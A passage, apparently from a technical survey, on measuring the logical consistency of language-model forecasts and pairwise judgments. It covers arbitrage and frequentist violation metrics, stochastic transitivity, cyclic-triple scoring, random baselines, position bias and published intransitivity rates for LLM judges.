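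For a negation pair, let a be the forecast for P and b the forecast for not-P. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, because any inconsistency left in the prices would be a further profit to collect. Adding up both markets, the trader earns

- 2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) if P is true,
- 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b) if P is false.

Raising p increases one profit and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. Write s for √(a(1 − b)) and t for √((1 − a)b). The profits are equal when p = s/(s + t), and both are then

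V = −2 log(s + t).

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, s is √0.2 ≈ 0.447 and t is √0.3 ≈ 0.548. Their sum is about 0.995, which gives V ≈ 0.010. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If a + b = 1, then s + t = 1 and the profit is zero.

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 only just fail. The profit falls quickly as the error gets smaller, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 give about 0.0001. The metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they give about 0.057, more than five times the profit from 0.5 and 0.6.

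For "Cond", let a, b and c be the forecasts for A, for B given A, and for "A and B". The trader moves the prices to p, q and pq, and earns

- log(p/a) + log(q/b) + log(pq/c) if A and B both happen,
- log(p/a) + log((1 − q)/(1 − b)) + log((1 − pq)/(1 − c)) if only A happens,
- log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + log((1 − pq)/(1 − c)) if A does not happen.

Setting the three equal gives

V = −2 log(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c))).

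For 0.5, 0.6 and 0.45, the two square roots are √0.135 ≈ 0.367 and √0.385 ≈ 0.620. They add up to 0.988, so V ≈ 0.024, more than twice the threshold. The trader moves all three prices, to about 0.55, 0.67 and 0.37, because nothing in the answers shows which forecast is wrong.

Paleka and colleagues also have a frequentist metric, which compares an inconsistency with the random variation one might expect in a good forecaster. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times for each question and reports how often the event occurred. If the true probability is x, the report has variance x(1 − x)/n. For a negation pair, the variances of the two reports add up, so Paleka and colleagues divide the gap by the corresponding spread:

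v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The forecasts stand in for the unknown true probabilities, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. With n = 400, the threshold is v = 0.129, which corresponds to a gap of 2.58 standard deviations. Chance alone would exceed that gap 1% of the time. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 give 0.128 and pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.143 and fail. The corresponding formula for "Cond" gives 0.24 for the three forecasts above. The value of n sets how strict the test is and doesn't estimate how much any particular model's answers vary.

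Both metrics need probabilities of events, which a model's next-word probabilities usually are not. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, SmolLM2-135M, the sentence "A computer is not an …". The model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055, since many other words would also fit. They adjust for the number of plausible words, which raises the figure to 0.58. When the sentence says "is" instead of "is not", the adjusted figure is 0.001. A tester who applied the negation rule to the unadjusted numbers would find a large violation that has little to do with what the model treats as true.

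### From single cycles to rates

Many tests ask the model to choose rather than state a probability, and its choice may vary from one trial to the next. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 9, 6 and 4, and the model picks each item in a pair with a chance proportional to its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into chances of winning. The model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time. These rates fit the ranking A, B, C, yet three independent answers, one for each pair, will form a cycle about 22% of the time, compared with 25% if each answer were a coin flip.

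One sampled cycle therefore does not show that the model's choice probabilities are faulty. The rule has to treat the rates themselves as the answers. Write p(A > B) for the rate at which the model picks A over B. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires, for any three items and whichever of them we call A, B and C, that

if p(A > B) ≥ ½ and p(B > C) ≥ ½, then p(A > C) ≥ ½.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that *weak stochastic transitivity* holds exactly when each item can be given a score such that the model picks the higher-scoring item more than half the time and splits evenly between items with equal scores. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that when p(A > B) and p(B > C) are both at least 50%, p(A > C) is at least as large as the larger of the two. If the model picks A over B 60% of the time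 and B over C 70% of the time, the weak rule requires it to pick A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong rule at least 70%.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober add versions of the weak rule that replace ½ with 0.75 or 0.9. They describe these as more demanding, but a model can pass them and fail the weak rule. For example, a model breaks the weak rule if it picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.6, but A over C with probability only 0.4. It still passes the other two versions, because they don't apply when no probability reaches 0.75.

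The strong rule follows if each item has a fixed score and every choice adds independent, identically distributed noise to each item's score. The chance of picking one item over another then depends only on the gap between their scores, and grows with it. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

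The strong rule can fail when some items' scores are noisier than others. Suppose a model always scores A at 2 and B at 1, but scores C at 0 in 80% of trials and at 3 in the other 20%. It picks A over B every time and B over C 80% of the time. The strong rule therefore requires it to pick A over C every time, but it does so only 80% of the time. The rule fails here only because the score for C is noisier, so the failure doesn't mean the model's judgment is wrong.

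Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, in which choices come from comparing noisy scores, satisfy the strong rule. This is true under their definition, which covers only independent, identically distributed noise. Many researchers use the term for models with any random scores, including scores that vary together. Choices that break the strong rule do not rule out these broader models.

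### Mixtures of consistent orderings

A model might also choose a different consistent ranking each time it answers. Suppose it is equally likely to use ABC, BCA or CAB, each listed from best to worst.

| Ordering | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | no |
| BCA | no | yes | yes |
| CAB | yes | no | yes |

A ranks above B in two of the three orderings, B above C in two, and C above A in two, so the model makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. This breaks weak stochastic transitivity, even though the model follows a consistent ranking every time. Muñoz's example of three job candidates ranked by skill, experience and reliability has the same orderings. A model that judged each pair of candidates by one of these qualities, chosen at random, would produce the same rates.

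However, mixing can only go so far. No ordering can place A over B, B over C and C over A, so at most two of these hold in any ordering the model uses. The three rates add up to the average number that hold, which is therefore also at most two:

p(A > B) + p(B > C) + p(C > A) ≤ 2.

This is the sum rule again, since the probabilities of three claims that cannot all be true add up to at most k − 1 = 2. Edgington gives an example. Someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher test mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. This limit does not apply if the three are playing tennis, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

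A sum above 2 cannot come from any mixture of consistent orderings. Suppose all three rates are 0.8, so they add up to 2.4. Even if the model follows some complete pattern of preferences on each occasion, that pattern must be a cycle at least 40% of the time, because only a cycle contributes 3 to the average.

The rules can disagree, as these sets of rates show:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak rule | Strong rule | Mixture limit |
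|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | pass | pass | pass |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | pass | fail | pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | pass | fail | fail |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | fail | fail | fail |

The right rule depends on what the tester wants to conclude. If the model's choices break the weak rule, no ranking agrees with its majority choices, unless some rates are exactly 50%. If they break the strong rule, they can't be explained by a single score per item with identically distributed noise. If they exceed the mixture limit, they can't be explained by any mix of consistent rankings.

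For up to five items, some mixture of orderings fits the rates if every triple stays within the limit in both directions around the cycle. With more items, other conditions also apply. A mixture can fit the rates even if the model didn't choose that way. For example, a model that follows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A half the time and the reverse cycle the other half would pick each item in a pair 50% of the time and pass all three rules.

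Psychologists have long argued about how to draw such conclusions from human choices. In 1969 Amos Tversky reported that some people had intransitive preferences between gambles. *Risky decision making* notes that a mixture of transitive preferences could have produced his data. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that any claim of intransitivity requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that unambiguous evidence is lacking.

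Testers must estimate the rates from a limited number of choices. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with frontal brain injuries, used up to 15 choices per pair. With 15 independent choices per pair, a model whose true rates are all two-thirds, exactly at the mixture limit, would appear to exceed that limit more than 40% of the time.

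Testers can avoid this problem if they have access to a language model's output probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober instruct a model to answer "1" or "2", read the probabilities of those two answers, and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives the exact choice rate for that prompt at a given temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The rate can still change if the tester rewords the question or swaps the options.

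## Building the question sets, asking them and scoring violations

To apply any of these rules, a tester needs many sets of questions that are related in the way the rule requires. Such sets are easy to build for rankings, because any three items will do. Forecasts take more work, and Paleka and colleagues used language models for most of it.

### From base questions to question sets

They began with base questions from three sources. They copied more than 500 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between May and mid-August 2024. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to discard questions that had vague criteria, had titles that did not match the detailed criteria, or did not concern real events. This left 242 questions.

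The second source was news articles. Articles report things that happened, so the answer to a question written from one is usually yes. GPT-4o therefore also wrote variants about other companies or places. A question about Tesla upgrading the software of 1.5 million cars in China became one about Ford in the United States. The researchers got 2,621 of these questions and used 1,000. Finally, GPT-4o made up 1,000 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. These had no answer key. The other two batches have one only because the researchers also wanted to compare consistency with accuracy.

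The next step is to derive related questions. Each base question P is paired with its negation, and two base questions P and Q can be combined into "P and Q" or "P or Q". GPT-4o wrote the combined questions, while ordinary code computed details such as the later of two deadlines. The forecaster sees each question alone, so a combined question must include the full criteria of both originals. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" can sound like a request to pick one, so the recommended wording in the prompt was "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?"

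Printing the two original questions and stating the logical operation between them would be safer, but Paleka and colleagues decided against it because an unnatural format might change how a model forecasts.

Many combinations are unnatural in any format. Their example is whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. For each check that combines base questions, they had a model rate 2,000 combinations from 0 to 10 on whether anyone might want to know the answer, and they kept the top 200. The resulting violation rate describes only natural combinations, and models may do worse on unnatural ones.

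Another model call then checks that the questions have the intended relation. For implications, the prompt includes examples. The model should reject the inference from "at least half the world's population lives in Asia in 2050" to "Asia has at least 3 billion residents in 2050", because it assumes a world population of at least 6 billion. It should accept the inference from an epidemic having more than 15 infections per 100,000 people to it having more than 10.

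Mistakes at this step cause false violations later. One of the prompt's examples of a valid implication is that a computer that can receive email must be connected to the internet, but an office network can deliver email without an internet connection. A sample question from Paleka and colleagues is titled as a question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its criteria allow a landing until December 31, 2030. A model that answers this question based on its title and the negated question based on the criteria could break the negation rule without contradicting itself.

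It is worth having a person read a random sample of the finished sets, because if 5% of the sets are faulty, a measured violation rate of 4% may not include any real violations.

### Asking, and asking again

Paleka and colleagues put each question to the forecaster separately. For each of their ten checks, they used 200 question sets from forecasting sites and 300 from the news, or 5,000 sets in all. Asking one set from each of the ten checks takes 30 forecasts, so the whole test needs 15,000 forecasts per model if the tester reuses no answers. With o1-preview, an expensive model at the time, they used only 50 sets per check.

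Prompts also need proofreading. The prompt for models that reason before answering mistakenly asks for a small probability if the question is unlikely to resolve NO. A model that followed this literally would give low forecasts for likely events.

A model may give a probability of 48% on one occasion and 50% on another for the same question. Paleka and colleagues allow for this noise by ignoring violations below a threshold. When the answers are choices, the tester can instead ask each question several times and take the majority answer.

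How well this works depends on how close the choices are. Take two models from the previous section, one with a noisy ranking (choice rates of 60%, 60% and 69%) and one whose choice rates form a loop, at two-thirds each. If the answers are independent, the majority choices form a cycle this often:

| Answers per pair | Noisy ranking | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | 19% | 42% |
| 15 | 8% | 76% |

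The two models are hard to tell apart with one answer per pair. Three answers per pair help only a little, and even fifteen leave some doubt about any single triple.

Repetition also takes many model calls. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested four judge models, which are language models used to pick the better of two outputs. Each judge compared 8 summaries of each of 30 documents on four criteria. Eight summaries make 28 pairs, and asking about each pair three times took 40,320 calls across the four judges. Asking fifteen times would have taken over 200,000.

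A tester who controls the model's random seed can remove some of the noise more efficiently. Christakis and colleagues flew a simulated spacecraft over higher and lower ground using the same seeds. Landing is easier over lower ground, and because the seeds matched, bad luck could not explain a worse result there.

Using several wordings for the repeats of a question, instead of one, tests how much the answer depends on the wording and requires no extra queries. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo paraphrase their comparison prompts ten times, and the models' agreement with human judgments varied across the versions even though they meant the same thing.

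### Counting cyclic triples

The simplest score for a ranking is the share of cyclic triples. With n items there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 5 items give 10 and 16 items give 560.

If the judge has compared every pair without ties, the number of wins per item is enough to count the cyclic triples without examining each one. Beineke and Harary (1965), in *The Maximum Number of Strongly Connected Subtournaments*, give a short proof. Every triple that is not cyclic has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with s wins beats both other items in s(s − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of items it beats. Summing this over all items gives the number of consistent triples, and the rest are cyclic.

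Suppose five items have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They account for 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 consistent triples, so the other 3 of the 10 triples are cyclic.

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a score by dividing it by the largest possible number of cyclic triples and subtracting the result from 1. This *coefficient of consistency* is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the most cyclic set of answers. For n items, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even, which Beineke and Harary derive by making the numbers of wins as equal as possible. Five items have at most five cyclic triples, which occur when each item wins twice, so the coefficient in the example is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

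A single answer can produce a score that looks this poor. Suppose a judge ranks five items in the order A, B, C, D, E, and nine of its ten pairwise answers follow that ranking, but it picks E over A. The items then have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The three cyclic triples are A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E, all of which include the E over A answer.

Liu and colleagues instead report the share of their randomly drawn K-item subsets that contain no cycle. For K = 3, this is the share of triples that are not cyclic, but larger values of K are much stricter. In the example, 70% of triples are free of cycles, but only two of the five four-item subsets are, because any that include both A and E contain a cycle. For K = 5, the score is zero. They report results for K = 5, which aren't comparable with a share of triples.

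The number of wins per item does not determine the score for K = 4. Beineke and Harary draw two sets of five items, each with win counts of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. One set has two four-item cycles and the other has three such cycles.

### What a coin-flipping judge would score

Testers need a random baseline to interpret a judge's score. A judge that decides each comparison by coin flip makes a quarter of triples cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles.

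K items have K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible outcomes. Liu and colleagues mistakenly give this number as 2^K, which for five items would be 32, fewer than the 120 ways to rank them. The correct number for five items is 1,024, so deciding each comparison by coin flip produces a consistent ranking 120/1,024 of the time, or about 12%.

| Items | Possible outcomes | Consistent rankings | Coin flips that give a ranking | Most triples that can be cyclic | Average coefficient for coin flips |
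|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 1 of 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 | 0.015% | 20 of 56 | 0.3 |

The example's coefficient of 0.4 is therefore below the coin-flipping average of 0.5, even though nine of the ten answers fit a ranking. With only five items, even a perfect score would not rule out guessing at the usual 5% level, because coin flips produce one 12% of the time. R Documentation's *circular {eba}* describes a function that computes the coefficient and tests it against random choice, a test worth running whenever the number of items is small.

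The table also shows that the share of cyclic triples can't exceed 36% with eight items. This maximum falls toward 25% as the number of items grows, so a judge that decides each comparison by coin flip scores close to the worst possible on a long list.

When Gupta and Kumar had Mistral-Small-3.1 judge how coherent the summaries were, only 4.1% of triples were cyclic on average. But on one document, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4%) were cyclic. Choosing each winner by coin flip would produce 14 on average, and the maximum is 20. Half of the documents had at least one cyclic triple, and the median rate was 1.8%, or about one triple.

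Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the share of documents with at least one violation and the spread of violation rates across documents, as well as the average rate. The share is comparable only between tests with the same number of items per document, because a judge with the same small error rate will produce a cycle in more documents if each has 16 summaries than if each has 8.

### Judges that score well without comparing anything

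A judge can also get a perfect transitivity score while ignoring the items. As an earlier example showed, it can do this by always picking the first option, if the tester names each pair in list order. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm for scoring transitivity uses only one order for each pair, although they also ran every comparison in the reverse order to measure stability.

Their results for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, suggest that this can happen in practice. When the model judged the coherence of summaries, 88.3% of the five-item subsets had no cycle. But when the researchers swapped the two summaries in the prompt, the model chose the same summary only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices. Random choices would also leave only about 12% of the subsets without a cycle, so noise alone cannot explain both figures. A strong tendency to pick one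 position could explain them, since the order of the list would then determine much of the ranking. Llama-2-7B is far behind current models, but its scores show why transitivity results should be reported with swap results.

The simplest remedy is to flip a coin for each pair to decide which item comes first. A judge that always picks the first option then behaves like a coin-flipping judge, and its score falls accordingly. The expected scores of three artificial judges show the difference:

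| Judge | Five-item sets without a cycle, list order | Five-item sets without a cycle, random order | Same choice after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 11.7% | 11.7% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer text | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third judge passes everything, because length is a perfectly consistent standard even when it has nothing to do with quality.

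Another remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, which doubles the number of questions. But a judge that always picks the first option then averages exactly 50% on every pair, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm counts 50% as a win for the item that comes earlier in the list, so the result is again a perfect ranking. If the tester instead drops every pair on which the judge's two answers disagree, this judge has no comparisons left and therefore no cycles. The tester therefore has to report how many comparisons remain.

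A forecaster can also score well by giving the same uninformative answer to every question. As the previous section showed, a forecaster that always says 50% satisfies seven of the ten checks, so its violation rate would be 30% if each check had equally many question sets. The reasoning model o1-mini scored worse on questions from the forecasting sites. It broke the rules in 46% of question sets, averaged over the same ten checks and using the arbitrage metric. A forecaster that always says 0% would score better than both, because it breaks only the negation rule.

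Publishing the spread of the forecasts alongside the violation rate would expose both. A tester can run a few artificial models like these through the whole procedure before testing a real one. If an artificial model gets a good score, the score needs to be reported with a second measure on which that model does badly.

### How far to trust the numbers

A ranking test produces many triples from few comparisons, which makes the sample look larger than it is. With 16 summaries there are 120 comparisons and 560 triples, and each comparison is part of 14 triples. If a judge follows a consistent ranking except that it picks the last item over the first, that one answer makes 14 triples cyclic. Larger subsets overlap even more, with each comparison appearing in one in twelve of the 4,368 five-item subsets.

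An error bar that treats the triples as independent will therefore be too narrow. A better method is to resample whatever the question sets share. If they were built from 30 documents, the tester draws 30 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average violation rate. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a rough confidence interval.

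If there is only one list of items, the tester can resample the items in the same way and skip any triple that contains the same item twice. For forecasts, the tester should resample the base questions. Paleka and colleagues made 2,000 question sets from 242 questions on forecasting sites, so many of the sets share a question, and one odd forecast can cause several violations.

Liu and colleagues draw at most 1,000 subsets and justify this cap with a formula for independent draws. A sample of that size estimates the share of acyclic subsets in a given set of answers to within about 3 percentage points, but it doesn't measure how the score would change with other documents. One of their three datasets has only 21 questions, and drawing more subsets from those 21 would not make the result more general.

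Finally, a test may find no violations. If the true violation rate is r, n independent question sets all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. This is below 5% when r is above roughly 3/n, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. For example, 300 sets without a violation put the rate below about 1%, while 50 sets, the number used per check for o1-preview, would only put it below 6%.

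This holds only if the sets are independent. A document with 16 summaries has 560 triples, but at most five of them can be picked without any two sharing a summary. Finding no violations in all 560 is therefore much weaker evidence than 560 independent successes would be.

The bound also applies only to question sets drawn the same way as the test sets. Someone who searches for violations on purpose, as researchers have done with chess positions, may find them much more often.

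## How often models' comparisons are intransitive, and why

A judge that decides each comparison by coin flip makes 25% of triples cyclic on average. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, language models made roughly 0.3% to 6% of triples cyclic when counted the same way, although some published figures are as high as 23%. The newest models tested came out in spring 2026, so later models may have different rates.

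### Measured rates

Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues asked five models, all without reasoning, which of two wrongs was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each wrong was described in one sentence and violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave each model 12 sets of 21 comparisons, for a total of 60 sets. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

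In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles agreed with all of the model's majority choices. Coin flips would produce such a ranking about once in 400 sets. The model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. The 24 sets with no such ranking failed. One cyclic triple out of 35 is enough to fail a set, so the 40% failure rate is not the share of triples that were cyclic.

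Swapping the order of the two options also changed the ranking or the list of violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, on decisions about who should get scarce help. The models compared households seeking homeless services in St. Louis, and patients arriving at an emergency department. The coefficient of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. On long lists, at most about a quarter of triples can be cyclic, so these coefficients mean that roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic.

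The model with the fewest cycles did not give the most repeatable ranking. When the models compared families seeking housing, about 3% of Llama's triples were cyclic and 5% of Qwen's. But when the researchers ranked the families twice, using separate samples of each model's comparisons, Qwen's two rankings agreed on about 97% of pairs and Llama's on 94%.

Rates look higher in a test where model judges compared long answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper does not give the number of triples, and it classes some triples as "not testable". In its example, B beats both A and C, so no result between A and C could complete a cycle.

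If they left all such triples out of the total, their rates are not comparable with the others. The total would then include only cycles and triples in which B comes between A and C, which together make up about a third of all triples for a mostly consistent judge. As a share of all triples, the rates would be about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%.

Gupta and Kumar found low average rates of intransitivity when models compared the coherence of summaries: 0.8% for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.4% for GPT-4o mini, 2.2% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4.1% for Mistral Small 3.1. Yet between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. They argue that the averages hide a problem, and describe the cycles both as "sparse noise" and as "not random noise".

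A document has 56 triples, so Llama's 0.8% rate of cycles means about 0.45 cycles per document. If cycles fell on documents independently and at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed. The same calculation gives 90% for Mistral, but only half of its documents had a cycle, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents than chance would predict.

Noise can cause some clustering of cyclic triples in particular documents, since one odd answer about eight summaries can make six triples cyclic. It would take at least three such answers to produce the 17 cyclic triples in Mistral's worst document.

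In an earlier study, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three chat models' answers to each of 805 instructions. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They report inconsistent preferences in 4% to 8% of cases for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These figures include inconsistent patterns with ties, because Xu and colleagues counted any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo had many ties because it often chose an answer by its position, which brought its average over the two orders close to 50%. A judge that picked a win, a loss or a tie at random would be inconsistent 52% of the time, since 14 of the 27 possible patterns are inconsistent. Without the tie category, only 0.25% to 2.9% of GPT-4-Turbo's cases and 0.25% to 2.0% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's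 were cyclic, far below the 25% expected from coin flips.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of intransitivity does not make it a good judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that after averaging cancels most of the position bias, other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers, decide the outcome. GPT-3.5-Turbo would then resemble the artificial judge that always picks the longer text.

| Study | Judges | What they compared | Cyclic triples |
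|---|---|---|---|
| Pokharel and colleagues | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | Households and patients | About 2–5% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Long answers | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% as published; perhaps 1.6%, 4.4%, 5.7% of all triples |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Coherence of summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chat answers | 0.25–2.9%, 0.25–2.0% |

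### Close contests

Cycles are more common when the items are similar in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 0.25% when the three chat models differed widely in strength and 2.9% when they were close.

Random error around a single ranking would produce this pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, A beats C almost 99% of the time, and a judge that compares each pair once gives cyclic answers in about 2% of cases. If the first two rates are 75%, cycles rise to 11%, and at 60% they reach the 22% of the earlier example. The effect of closeness is therefore not evidence that the judge has circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors, though Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have them too.

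Counting cycles ignores how strong each preference is. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C with certainty, a 49% chance of preferring A to C counts the same as a 0% chance. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure *soft non-transitivity deviation*. For each of the three pairs, they use the other two to predict the preference under the Bradley–Terry model, in which score gaps add up. They then average the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities.

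Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8 and A to C with probability 0.6. These preferences contain no cycle, but no single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them. Under that model, the first two probabilities imply 0.94 for A over C, not 0.6. Similarly, combining the probability for A over C with either of the others implies 0.27 for the remaining pair, not 0.8.

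However, the measure also penalizes consistent judges that give probabilities near 1. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with probability 0.99. The Bradley–Terry prediction for A over B is then 0.5, because A and B do equally well against C. This judge gets about the same deviation as the previous one, although its ranking is consistent. The measure tests whether preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, which is a stronger requirement than transitivity.

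### When the baseline changes the leaderboard

The AlpacaEval leaderboard ranks chat models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two rankings.

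The overall win rates contained no cycles, so a ranking can depend on the baseline even without cycles. Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time. Against baseline X, A wins 60% of the time and B wins 65%, so B ranks higher. Against baseline Y, A wins 75% and B wins 70%, so A ranks higher. The rates among A, B and X violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat X at least as often as B does. If that rule held for every triple of models, changing the baseline could not reverse the order of two models.

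Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68%. With 805 instructions, each of these rates has a standard error of up to 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of four points is not strong evidence. Models of nearly equal strength would swap places in some lists even with a perfectly transitive judge.

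Cycles appeared among the overall win rates when the researchers assigned positions at random and used a single judgment per comparison. Qwen 1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen. Comparing every pair of models reduces dependence on a baseline but requires many more judgments.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Liu and colleagues found that ten models from 2023 and 2024 were less consistent judges when prompted to reason step by step before answering. Across three tasks, the share of five-item subsets without a cycle fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other. It fell from 93% to 79% for DeepSeek-V2 judging summaries, and from 88% to 43% for Llama-2-7B.

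Xu and colleagues saw the same effect with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. For three chat models of similar strength, step-by-step reasoning raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47 out of 805, even though it reduced position bias. For one pair of chat models, the judge kept its preference on 572 instructions when the order of the answers was swapped, up from 473.

Liu and colleagues suspect shifting standards, but reasoning may also make the final answer noisier. When the model answers without reasoning, a tester can read how strongly it leans toward each option. After writing several sentences of argument, the model may be almost certain of one option, even though a different argument might have led it to the other.

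These results may not carry over to models trained to reason. Chawla and colleagues tested several such models, using the answer each gave after reasoning. OLMo 3 7B Think had the largest excess violations of strong stochastic transitivity on all four of their tasks, and gpt-oss-20b had some of the smallest. OLMo is also the smallest model they tested, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

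### Three possible causes

A model could have one consistent ranking and make random errors in applying it. Such errors explain why cycles are more common in close contests, but random sampling cannot explain every cycle. Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities for fixed prompts instead of sampling answers, and the majority choices still contained a cycle in 24 of 60 sets.

Pokharel and colleagues offer a different argument against simple noise. If the items in a list are evenly spaced in score, then as the list gets longer, most triples contain items that are far apart and easy to distinguish. They prove that the share of cyclic triples then falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of items. In their data, the share stayed about the same in larger samples, so they conclude that the models' errors do not follow this pattern.

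The flat rate does not support that conclusion. The smaller lists were random samples of households or patients from the full list, so each triple in them is a random triple from the full list. The expected share of cyclic triples is therefore the same at every sample size, whatever causes the cycles. Adding households from the same city also packs the scores closer together without necessarily extending their range.

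Position bias can produce cycles even without randomness. Suppose a model scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2, and adds 1.5 points to whichever option comes first. If each pair is presented in alphabetical order, the model picks A over B (1.5 to 1), B over C (2.5 to 2) and C over A (2 to 1.5).

| Pair | Choice with the lower-scoring item first | Choice with the higher-scoring item first |
|---|---|---|
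| A and B | A (1.5 against 1) | B (2.5 against 0) |
| B and C | B (2.5 against 2) | C (3.5 against 1) |
| A and C | C (2 against 1.5) | C (3.5 against 0) |

In the middle column, the extra points reverse the two close comparisons but not the third, which creates a cycle. In the right-hand column, the same model gives the ranking C, B, A. Something similar may have happened in Wasson and colleagues' test, where 8 of 30 combinations of model and severity fit a single ranking in one order of presentation but not in the other.

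Xu and colleagues separated the instructions on which swapping the order of two answers never reversed GPT-4-Turbo's preference from those on which it did at least once. For the three similar chat models, cycles occurred on 22 of the 588 instructions with a reversal (3.7%) and on 1 of the 217 without one (0.5%). Position bias probably causes some of these cycles, but the comparison overstates its effect, because a swap is also more likely to reverse a preference when the answers are close in quality.

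The remaining possibility is a mixture of consistent rankings, whose combined choice rates can form a loop.

### Testing for more than one ordering

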